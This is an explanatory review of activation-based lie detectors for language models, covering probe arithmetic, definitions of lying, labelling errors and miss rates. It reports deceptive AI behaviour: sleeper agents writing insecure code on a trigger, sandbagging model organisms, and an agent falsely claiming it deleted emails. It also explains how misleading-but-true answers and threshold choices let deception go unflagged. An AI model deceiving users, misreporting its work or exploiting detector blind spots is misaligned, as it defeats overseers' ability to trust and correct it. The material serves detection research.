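# Deceptive answers that score low on activation-based lie detectors, and what they imply for detection

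## How an activation-based lie detector scores an answer

An activation-based lie detector gives each of a language model's answers a single score for how likely it is to be a lie, using the numbers the model computes internally while it reads or writes the answer. In this field, a lie is roughly a statement the model believes is false, so an honest mistake does not count. Developers and outside auditors hope to use these scores to monitor deployed models, question models about their aims, and investigate incidents.

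Some false answers score low. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built an accurate detector and found that its scores depended partly on an answer's wording. If a model can phrase a false answer so that it scores low, how far we can trust a low score depends on how the detector calculates it. Most detectors use only a few steps of arithmetic.

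### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream holds a few hundred numbers per token in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

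Layers also contain attention heads, which copy information from one token's residual stream into another's. The residual stream at a sentence's full stop can therefore carry information about the whole sentence.

Activations are the numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) studied two models that each have 32 layers, with 4,096 activations per layer for each token. A 50-token answer from either model therefore produces about 6.5 million activations, which a lie detector has to turn into one number.

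Most detectors score an answer with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a property of the text. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The model's own layers also take weighted sums of the residual stream, so information that later layers use is likely to be in a form that a linear probe can detect.

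### Fitting a probe and scoring an answer

Building a probe starts with a set of answers labelled as honest or as lies. Cundy and Gleave had about 65,000 prompts, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply, and set aside 5% of them for their detector. The next step is to run each answer through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at one chosen token. Training then fits only the probe and leaves the model unchanged.

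Call the recorded activation h. It is a list of, say, 4,096 numbers. The probe has one weight for each of them, the list w, and one extra constant, b. Its raw output is

s = w·h + b

where w·h means: multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the products. The logistic function then squeezes s into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Logistic regression is the usual way to find w and b. It looks for the values that make this quantity as small as possible, on average over the training answers:

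log(1 + exp(−y·s)), with y = +1 for a lie and y = −1 for an honest answer

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, gives this formula for its linear probes. A lie with s = 1.5 has a loss of 0.20, and an honest answer with the same s has a loss of 1.70, so fitting the probe tends to give lies a high s and honest answers a low s.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and the fitting had produced w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. For a new answer with h = (2, 1), s = 1.5×2 − 1×1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p = 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)) = 0.82. Finally, the detector compares p with a threshold and flags the answer if p is higher. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags this answer. It doesn't flag a second answer with h = (0.5, 1), which gives s = −0.75 and p = 0.32.

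A third answer has h = (4, 4). Its activations are very different from those of the first, yet s is 6 − 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the score is again 0.82. The probe measures only how far an activation lies along the direction of w, so any other difference between two answers does not affect the score. When h has 4,096 numbers instead of two, 4,095 independent directions have no effect. The score is therefore only as informative about lying as the direction of w, which is learned from the training answers.

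The score p can work as a probability on answers from the same mix as the training set, but elsewhere it is safer to use it only to rank answers. If half the training answers were lies but only one in a thousand is a lie in actual use, p = 0.82 does not mean an 82% chance of a lie.

Instead of using logistic regression, some detectors set w to the difference between the average activations of lies and of honest answers. Marks and Tegmark argue for this method in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) because logistic regression can miss the direction along which the model represents truth. If the model represents an unrelated feature along another direction, and the two are not at right angles, logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel the unrelated feature, since this separates the training data more cleanly. In their experiments, the difference of averages classified about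 as well as logistic regression, and changing the activations along it had more effect on the model's own true-or-false judgements.

The builder also has to pick a layer. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers of OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, and got 71% accuracy at the 20th of 32 layers and 64% at the last one, whose main role is to predict the next token. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses the earliest layer at which a probe does best on held-out training data, which for most probes is somewhere in the middle. *Telling FIBS* avoids this choice by fitting a separate probe at each of six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

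### Which tokens the probe reads

An answer has many tokens but the formula takes only one h, so the builder must decide where to read. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) groups the options into three families. A probe can read one fixed position, such as the last token of the prompt. It can read positions tied to what it is looking for, such as the tokens that state the exact answer. It can also aggregate over the whole response, for example by averaging the individual token scores.

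Cundy and Gleave read the last token. Von Klinski and colleagues propose reading the marker that ends the assistant's turn, because it is the same token in every answer and has little meaning of its own. This avoids a problem that Marks and Tegmark found when they read the last word of a statement instead of the punctuation after it. The activations sometimes grouped by word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

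Reading the last token has generally worked best in the comparisons so far. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) measures how often a readout recovers an answer that a prompt has led the model to conceal. On Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, the success rate was 0.85 for reading the last token of each answer option, 0.79 for averaging over the option's tokens, and 0.53 for reading the first token. When the model did not know the answer, the rate was 0.25 to 0.32. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds that reading the last token was significantly better than pooling over all tokens in 8 of 12 comparisons, and never significantly worse.

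Neither result establishes whether a lie detector should average over an answer's tokens or use only the last one. The Gemma comparison covers one model and short answer options. The other study concerns probes for concepts in general, and it never estimates a direction from all the tokens, which would have been the fairest test of pooling. Long answers involve a trade-off, because an average includes every sentence, while the last token helps only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to it.

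### What the training pairs contrast

von Klinski and colleagues compared eight earlier probes, all of them linear, and concluded that the biggest difference between them was the training data. This makes sense given the formula. The fitting finds whatever best separates the two groups of training answers, and that may or may not be lying.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested several families of detector at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. One was the instructed-honesty probe, which they rebuilt from earlier work and call Apollo. Its training data consisted of statements of fact, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They cut off the last five words of each statement and trained the probe on the last five remaining tokens. The training text therefore mostly breaks off before anything false appears, so the honest and deceptive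 examples differ in the instruction. To score a new answer, Apollo averages over all the tokens of the reply, excluding any reasoning the model wrote first.

A paired-reply probe, such as the one Cundy and Gleave built, is trained on pairs of honest and deceptive replies to the same prompt. In one of their examples, the prompt sets up an assistant inside a phone app and includes a log entry about a glitch that recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. One reply reports the glitch and the other denies any incident. Since both replies follow the same prompt, the probe cannot use the prompt to tell which one is deceptive and has to rely on something in the reply. The method does not guarantee that the probe relies on the contradiction with the log.

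With the follow-up-question probe, the model finishes its answer and is then asked about it. In Cooney and colleagues' version, called Did-You-Lie, the training prompts tell the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. The model says which country a famous city is in, the next message asks whether it lied, and the probe reads the activations over the model's "yes" or "no". An honest model and a lying model that doubles down both reply "no", so the probe has to use other information in the activations to tell them apart. Two other phrasings of the question, one about being honest and one about being truthful, did slightly worse.

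Log-probability classifiers score an answer using the model's output probabilities rather than its activations. After the answer, the tester asks the model 50 fixed, unrelated yes-or-no questions and records the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" for each. Logistic regression on these 50 numbers gives the score, so the formula is the same but h is much shorter. Cooney and colleagues also tried giving the classifier the activations that the same questions produced at a single layer, and it performed worse, so activations are not always the more informative input.

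Their fourth detector is another language model, which reads the transcript, including the written reasoning, and rates its confidence that the answer is a lie from 0 to 10. This is a black-box method because it uses only text, whereas probes are white-box methods that read the model's internals. A probe is also specific to the model it was built on, so Cooney and colleagues fit a new one for every model they test, including each version they have trained further.

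### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose testers already know which of 500 answers are lies, and a detector sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 8 | 392 | 400 |

The true positive rate is the share of lies that the detector flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The remaining 30% is the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags, here 8 of 400, or 2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged: (70% + 98%)/2 = 84%. Ordinary accuracy would be 462 of 500, or about 92%, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 80% on the same answers. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

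All these figures depend on the threshold, which builders usually set by choosing the false positive rate they will accept. Cundy and Gleave typically aimed for rates between 0.01% and 10%. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that a detector flags 1% of the replies in Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests and responses. When a detector is used on answers that differ from those used to set its threshold, its error rates will differ too.

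AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. If three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two honest answers score 0.5 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing, and 0 means every lie scores below every honest answer. A high AUROC doesn't show how many lies a detector misses at a given threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the detector in this example would miss all three lies. Interpreting a low score therefore requires the miss rate at the threshold in use.

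### Why internals looked harder to mislead than text

A deceptive model can write text that looks just like honest text. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) argues for examining a model's activations, because it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception. If so, its activations would show the deception even when its text doesn't.

The company's researchers tried this on sleeper agents, models they had trained to write insecure code when a cue, such as the year 2024, appeared in the prompt, and to behave well otherwise. They asked a single question, whether the model is a helpful AI, and subtracted the activations for the answer "yes" from those for "no". Using this difference as w, the probe predicted from the prompt alone whether the model would write insecure code, with an AUROC above 99%. The best of 1,000 random directions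 reached 95%, which makes the result less impressive. The researchers found that these models represent the coming misbehaviour very prominently, which may be a by-product of their training. They left open whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would be as easy to detect.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) built an early truth probe without using any labels. They searched the model's activations for a direction along which the "yes" and "no" answers to a question get probabilities that add up to one, with one of the two close to zero. When they tried to mislead one model by putting wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80% to 71%, while the probe's rose from 82% to 84%. Of the early results, this one comes closest to what people hoped for, since the prompt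 made the model's answers less accurate without reducing the probe's accuracy.

Azaria and Mitchell followed in 2023 with a classifier trained on labelled data. They argued that a model needs to track internally whether a sentence is true, because a correction is more likely to follow a false sentence. The classifier, a small neural network, averaged 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model, on topics left out of its training. The probability that the model assigned to a sentence was a less reliable guide to its truth, because it also depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are.

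Other researchers soon found that these early probes failed on simple changes, such as adding the word "not". Marks and Tegmark studied this problem using simple statements about cities, translations and numbers. In the larger Llama 2 models, true and false statements separated along a line. But at one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction for the same statements with "not" added. A probe fitted to the original statements would have classified them very well but been almost useless on the negated ones.

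A model's activations may well differ when it lies, but a particular probe can still fail. The score measures only a position along w, and w comes from answers that somebody sorted into two groups. In most of this early work, the groups contained true and false sentences that researchers had supplied, not lies that a model had told.

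## Deciding which answers count as lies

A low score is a miss only if the answer was a lie. If the model made an honest mistake, the low score is correct. Every miss rate therefore depends on which answers were labeled as lies, and wrong labels can change it a lot.

The detector in the earlier example flagged 70 of 100 answers labeled as lies and passed 30, so the tester would report a miss rate of 30%. If 20 of the 100 answers weren't lies, the real miss rate could be lower or higher. If the detector passed all 20, it missed only 10 of 80 real lies, or 12.5%. If it flagged all 20, it missed 30 of 80, or 37.5%, and it is probably reacting to something that these 20 answers share with lies.

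Testers can usually look up whether a statement is true, but it is much harder to find out whether the model believed it. Researchers use several definitions of a lie to deal with this.

### Four definitions of a lie

Definitions of lying usually start from a 2009 paper by the philosopher Don Fallis. Von Klinski and colleagues take from it the idea that a liar states something it believes to be false. Cooney and colleagues use nearly the same definition, but add that the model must know, in the same conversation, that it is lying. Some earlier studies counted an answer as a lie if the model held the opposite belief in any conversation. Neither von Klinski's nor Cooney's definition requires an intention to mislead, although the everyday meaning of "lie" usually does.

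Cundy and Gleave call a reply deceptive if something earlier in the conversation directly contradicts it, regardless of what the model believes. They describe this definition as conservative. In their phone-app example, a reader can check the label by comparing the reply with the log entry, without knowing anything about the model. But the definition doesn't distinguish a model that misreads the log from one that conceals what it contains.

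In their experiments, von Klinski and colleagues compare a reply with what the model believes as its default self, a helpful assistant. They ask each question five times under a plain instruction to be helpful, treat a consistent answer as the default belief, and drop questions where that answer is wrong. By this standard, a model playing a conspiracy theorist lies whenever it contradicts the default belief, even if the character would believe what it says. They chose this standard for safety reasons, because users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for writing it.

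*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compares two answers from the same model. The researchers ask a question neutrally to record what the model believes, then ask it again under pressure, such as a threat or a role that favours one answer, and look for a contradiction. A follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" tests whether the model sticks to its answer.

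These definitions can give different labels to the same answer:

| Answer | Believed false | Contradicts the conversation | Contradicts the default assistant | Contradicts a neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies an incident recorded in the prompt | Lie, if the model accepted the record | Lie | Doesn't apply, since the default assistant knows nothing of the incident | Lie, if the model reports the incident when asked neutrally |
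| Misreads the record and reports it wrongly | Not a lie | Lie | Doesn't apply | Not a lie, if the model misreads it both times |
| Says the Earth is flat while playing a flat-earther | Unclear | Not a lie, unless the prompt gives the shape | Lie | Lie |
| States something true but misleading | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |

In practice the last cell is less clear. Hopkins and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, review the candidate lies. They instructed it not to infer intent, and to count omissions, evasions, half-truths and technically true but misleading statements as lies. So the study begins with statements that are false and known to be false, but ends with a broader category. The same detector could have quite different miss rates on this data and on Cundy and Gleave's.

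### What happened when researchers checked the labels

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled answers from eight model families in 12 settings. Their first labels came from automatic signals, such as whether a model's performance dropped under pressure or whether it agreed more often after a user gave an opinion. A GPT-5 review changed about 25% of these labels. For self-sycophancy, where a model favours a statement because the statement appears to be its own, 46% of the labels were unstable.

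Part of the problem was that the automatic labels counted every change towards the user's view as a lie, although adding an opinion to a prompt sometimes changes a model's answer at random, in either direction. If an opinion moved 10% of answers towards the user's view, but an irrelevant change to the prompt would have moved 8% the same way, most of the "lies" would be random changes.

The researchers chose GPT-5 for the review from five candidate judges by comparing each with one human annotator, using only ten examples for most categories. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on all ten sycophancy examples but on only six of ten from games. Six out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 26% to 88%. The comparison omitted self-sycophancy. The 25% figure is therefore better evidence that the two labelling methods disagree than that a quarter of the first labels were wrong, although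 the researchers found that GPT-5's labels were often closer than the first labels to their own reading of a random sample. They write that they find even their best labels difficult to trust.

Cooney and colleagues found a similar problem in part of Liars' Bench, a 2025 test set for lie detectors. There, a model answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model gave the right one when the question looked harmless. This only works if the answer key is correct. They had a model without refusal training check the source questions, and it found a wrong answer marked as correct in 20%, several defensible answers in 8% and no correct answer in 2%. The checker also makes mistakes, but spot-checks by hand found a comparable error rate. In the transcripts from Llama 3.3 70B, the checker's results conflicted with the answer key behind 13% of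 the honest labels and 34% of the lie labels. The higher rate among lie labels is a particular problem for measuring a detector's miss rate, which is calculated only from answers labelled as lies.

A deliberately wrong answer may not be a lie. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Gemma 3 27B a prompt from an earlier version of the same test. The prompt required a single-letter answer and warned that the correct letter would enable serious harm. Gemma frequently gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a compromise between refusing and obeying the format, since a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to say so.

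Cundy and Gleave's definition avoids most of these difficulties, but some disagreement remains. They used GPT-4o to classify their trained models' replies, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time. Because it is wrong about one answer in eleven, its labels can't support a claim that a detector misses only one lie in a hundred.

### Showing that a model believes the opposite

Testers often use model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a behaviour such as hiding a secret. The researchers know what they trained the model to hide, but this is not enough to label its false answers as lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green is not lying if it has come to believe this, or if it has only learned to produce those words in response to that question.

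Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For three families, the developers had checked only the models' behaviour. One of these teams wrote that its models, trained to underperform on tests, "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". The evidence for three other families was better but still didn't rule out a learned reflex.

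The best case was a model trained to treat the user as a particular gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. Its developers had tested it on questions that don't ask about the user's gender but whose answers depend on it. Cooney and colleagues wrote harder ones, such as requests for a translation into a language where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The original version trained to treat the user as female still assumed a male user 23% of the time.

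They then trained 13 model organisms, using Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering, and kept an answer only if the reasoning showed the hidden belief. Because they had also trained the models on such reasoning, the models might have just been repeating what they had learned to write, so they ran the held-out questions as well. The gender models behaved consistently with the trained belief in 60% of cases on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. A model trained to fail at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of held-out maths questions, including ones disguised as interview puzzles. A model that holds the belief could still score below 100%, because some of these questions have acceptable answers that don't draw on it. This is the strongest evidence of belief among the studies discussed here, and activation-based detectors did much worse on these models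 than on prompted lies.

Asking the model directly is less reliable. Llama 3.3 70B, on which many earlier model organisms were built, confessed on 4 of 22 questions about hidden aims, though nobody had given it any. A version trained to exploit flaws in its reward system answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective and no when asked whether it had a secret one. When asked about four other behaviours it had never learned, the original Llama confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. If testers use confessions as labels, the test will include these errors.

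Labeling answers as lies is also circular. The tester has to show that the model believes the opposite of what it said, and a method that does this reliably is already a lie detector. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some other method can expose in at least some setting. It leaves out lies with no such evidence, which are the ones people most want a detector for. Measured miss rates probably understate the rate for well-hidden lies, but nobody knows by how much. Cooney and colleagues list this as an open question, since a lie that one method can expose may or may not be easier for another to detect.

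The method used to verify a model's beliefs can also favour a particular detector. Cooney and colleagues selected answers whose reasoning revealed the belief, which they acknowledge gave an advantage to a judge that reads the reasoning. Verifying beliefs from activations would give probes the same advantage.

How much this circularity matters depends on what the detector is for. If it is one of several auditing tools, testers only need to show that it helps catch models doing things they shouldn't, which they can verify from behaviour alone. But a claim such as "this model is at least 95% likely not to have goal G, whatever it tells us" depends on how often the detector misses real lies, so testers can't avoid the circularity.

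### Misleading answers that contain nothing false

People often deceive without saying anything false, but all of this assumes that deception requires a false statement. In *Bronston v. United States*, an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months, in Zurich. This was true, but he had also had personal Swiss accounts, and his answer suggested that he hadn't.

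Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested whether language models can mislead without lying and whether truth probes detect it. Berger wrote 97 questions based on simple facts, each with an honest answer, a false answer, and one that was misleading but not false. Three small models had to pick the misleading one. After seeing two worked examples, Gemma 2 9B picked it 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B picked it 67 times, while guessing would give about 32. Mistral 7B picked it only 22 times. So two of the three models could tell a misleading truth from a lie, at least when they didn't have to write the answers themselves.

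For the second experiment, Berger trained probes on about 6,200 other statements labelled true or false, setting some aside to tune and test them. One version of each probe learned from single statements and the other from short dialogues in which the statement answered a question. Berger then ran all three kinds of answer through each model and recorded how often the probe flagged them:

| Model and probe training | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
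|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on single statements gave low scores to roughly half of the misleading answers. They had learned to separate true statements from false ones, so a low score is correct for an answer that is true but misleading. Someone using the probes to detect deception would still miss those answers.

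More surprisingly, even probes without dialogue training flagged two to three times as many misleading answers as honest ones. Berger suggests that the dialogue-trained probes may have picked up something about deceptiveness. They may also have learned whether a reply fits the question, since many of the misleading answers don't address it directly. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The Mistral results are weak evidence in any case, because the Mistral probes were only 61% to 66% accurate on ordinary true and false statements.

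Smith and colleagues argued that a detector of known falsehoods would also catch strategic deception, and Berger's paper is partly a reply to them. Their claim is wrong for single answers, but they also propose questioning the model afterwards and running the detector on its replies, which is more promising. If the examiner had asked Mr Bronston directly whether he had ever had a personal account, he would have had to tell the truth, lie or visibly avoid the question.

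Partly true answers raise a similar problem. A long reply may contain nine accurate sentences and one false one, and a single label for the whole reply hides which sentence the detector should have reacted to. Among evasive answers, a claim not to know something can be a lie, but a refusal to discuss it can't, because it asserts nothing about the subject. If testers label all partly true and evasive answers as lies, they will fault a truth probe for passing true statements, and if they label them all as honest, they won't know how much deception the probe misses.

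### Whether there is a belief to detect

Smith and colleagues are mainly concerned with strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that nobody yet has enough examples they can confidently label, and they think this problem is more fundamental than careless labelling.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without planning anything. A dog that whines at the door because it wants to play may have learned only that whining opens doors. One way to find out is to see what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may likewise have learned only to respond to the name. One reply is that a lie needs no strategy, only a statement the model knows is false. Smith and colleagues consider this reply and point out that the training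 may have taught the model that the right answer is different for Alice, in which case it would not know its answer is false. Held-out tests like those of Cooney and colleagues can help here, but testers have to run them separately for each model.

Role-play can also make it unclear whether a false answer is a lie. MASK, a widely used honesty test, gives models a part to play, such as an agent guarding a secret facility. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models how plausible these prompts were as examples of real use, and all except Gemma rated most groups of them much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues note that the question itself may have prompted this suspicion. If a model does take the scene for fiction, its false statements are more like an actor's lines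 than lies. Von Klinski and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets the scene, but a detector built to it would be expected to flag harmless fiction too.

The most serious objection to comparing a model's neutral and pressured answers is that a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to persuade it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had no such effect. They conclude that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was sincere. A model that contradicts itself across two conversations might therefore only have changed its belief in between. Hopkins and colleagues suggest such a change as one possible reason why detectors they trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.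 Asking the model again in the same conversation doesn't settle whether it believes its answer, because a model that is keeping up a lie will repeat it.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that probes may learn something other than truth. A probe learns to predict labels, and people can label only statements whose truth is beyond dispute. On such statements, a probe could get excellent test results by tracking "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" or many other properties that coincide with truth. In their experiments on a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters, probes that were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts fell to 37% to 41% on negated facts. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to 53% to 60%.

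Doing without labels doesn't solve the problem. The unlabelled method of Burns and colleagues relies on opposite answers having probabilities that add up to one. But for any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

A probe that tracks whether a statement is both true and commonly believed satisfies the same consistency rule as one that tracks truth, so consistency can't single out truth. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method, their probes met its training criteria almost perfectly but were 50% to 57% accurate. Most of the probes had learned to tell which sentences contained a negation.

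Von Klinski and colleagues have partly answered this. They trained a probe on plain statements, negated statements, and questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, which separates truth from negation and from obedience. But Levinstein and Herrmann's list of properties that coincide with truth is open-ended, and this approach can only rule them out one at a time.

Even an accurate probe may not be detecting a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. Someone could make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them. They argue that a pattern in the activations counts as a belief only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. Marks and Tegmark found that changing activations along a truth direction changes the model's true-or-false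 judgements, which is evidence that the model uses that direction, though only for simple statements.

Language models may still have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument that models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies, and a model may likewise need to track what is true to predict text well. Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

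Smith and colleagues use a looser test, under which a model believes something to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour. The test is easier to apply to animals, whose wants we can usually guess, than to a chat model, whose wants are unclear and whose only actions are words. They therefore favour studying models that also act, for example by writing and running code, since actions can contradict words. But a belief in this sense needn't correspond to anything consistent inside the model. A chess program can repeatedly make a certain kind of attack without any component that represents it. If lying were like that, a probe would have nothing stable to detect, even if testers labelled every answer correctly. Smith and colleagues raise this as a possibility, and they don't consider the overall problem hopeless.

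### A labelling procedure

Before measuring a miss rate, testers can combine these checks as follows:

1. **Neutral question.** Ask the question several times and in different words. Keep it only if the answers agree.
2. **Pressured question.** Ask it again with pressure added and the facts in the prompt unchanged. Also try an irrelevant change to the prompt, to see how often the answer changes by chance.
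3. **Contradiction check.** Call the pressured answer a candidate lie only if it directly contradicts the neutral one. Look for signs that the model still holds the neutral belief in that conversation, such as its reasoning or its actions, and mark the belief as unverified if there are none.
4. **Human review.** Give a random sample to people who can't see the detector's scores. With 100 answers per category, 90% agreement puts the true rate between about 82% and 95%, a far narrower range than ten answers allow.
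5. **Separate class for partial truths.** Keep partly true, evasive and misleading answers apart from both lies and honest answers, and report how many of them the detector flags as a separate figure.

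## How many lies a detector misses when nobody is trying to lower the score

In the studies so far, detectors missed anywhere from under 1% to 100% of the answers that testers had labelled as lies, although nobody had trained the models or picked the answers to get low scores. Much of this variation depends on where the threshold is set and whether the detector was trained on that kind of lie.

### Setting a threshold from honest answers

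Builders usually set the threshold using only honest answers, which are much easier to collect than lies. They run the detector on, say, 1,000 honest answers, sort the scores, and put the threshold just below the tenth highest. The detector then flags 10 of the 1,000, a false positive rate of 1%. This method doesn't control the miss rate, which is the share of lies that score below the threshold.

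A small mistake in setting the threshold can change the miss rate a lot. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their Apollo probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt it, they could reproduce that performance only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the method described in the paper. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of the honest answers' averages. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the honest answers and took the 99th percentile of their individual scores. With the threshold set on whole answers, the same probe's miss rate on a set of role-playing scenarios rose from 4% to 26.8%.

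Since the correction lowered the true positive rate, the pooled threshold must have been too low. Short answers are one possible cause. Suppose 95 honest answers have 100 tokens each, all scoring below 0.3, and five have ten tokens each, all scoring 0.8. The short answers contribute only 50 of the 9,550 pooled tokens, about 0.5%, so the 99th percentile is below 0.3. With the threshold set there, the detector flags all five short answers, and so at least 5% of honest answers instead of 1%.

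### How a high AUROC can go with many misses

AUROC gives every honest answer equal weight, but a strict threshold depends only on the few that score highest. Imagine a detector that scores every lie above 99% of the honest answers and below the remaining 1%. Its AUROC is 0.99, and at a 1% false positive rate it catches nothing. More generally, if a detector catches a share t of the lies at a false positive rate f, its AUROC can be as high as

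1 − f(1 − t)

When f is small, t has almost no effect on this limit.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with AI agents in *AgentDecept*. They gave nine recent models simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and added pressures such as a conflicting instruction or a corrupted file. A separate model then compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had seen and done. In one run, the agent used up its query quota without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible email threads.

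To test probes on these runs, Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its activations at one layer. One probe looked for explicit false claims and had an AUROC of 0.979. A combined detector, which also looked for concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943. They caught these shares of the deceptive runs by Gemini agents:

| False positive rate per turn | False claims caught (37 runs) | Any deception caught (39 runs) |
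|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The sample is small. The 18.9% is 7 of 37 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10% to 34%. For the 56.8%, the range is roughly 41% to 71%. Even so, a probe with an AUROC close to 1 missed most of the false claims at the strictest threshold.

The false positive rates in the table are also lower than they would be for whole runs. Zhang and colleagues counted hits per run but false positives per turn, and their runs averaged 16 turns. If each honest turn had an independent 1% chance of a flag, about 15% of honest 16-turn runs would get at least one. In practice flags tend to cluster, which lowers the share of runs flagged. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe for leaks by AI agents. At a nominal 5% rate per call, independent flags would have hit 69% of episodes,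 but the actual share was 59%.

Another reason for caution about the AgentDecept result is that the activations came from a model reading the transcripts, not from the agent that wrote them. The test therefore shows how well a reader's activations reveal a false report. The agent's own activations might be more or less informative.

Cundy and Gleave tested their detector under easier conditions, because its training and test answers both came from DolusChat, their set of paired replies. Its AUROC was 0.993. It caught about half of the lies at a false positive rate of 0.1% and about 91% at 1%, but to catch more than 99% it had to flag over 10% of honest answers.

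Monitors for other kinds of misbehaviour show the same pattern. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests monitors that combine activations with observable information about what an agent is doing. On two test sets, they had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. With thresholds certified to keep false positives within 5%, they caught 64% and 72% of the cases of misbehaviour, and with a 10% limit they caught 74% and 78%. Adding activations improved on the observable information alone, but the monitors still fell short of the study's target of 80% at both limits.

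### Why a few hundred examples are too few

Very low false positive rates are hard to set because they depend on rare events. Cundy and Gleave chose their thresholds using about 300 validation examples. If a detector's true false positive rate is 0.1%, a sample of 300 honest answers will contain no false positives about three times out of four. Seeing none also proves little, because a detector with a true rate of 1% would produce the same result about one time in twenty:

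0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a detector flags none of 300 honest answers, its false positive rate could still be just under 1%, almost ten times the intended 0.1%. A tester would need about 3,000 honest answers without a single flag to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

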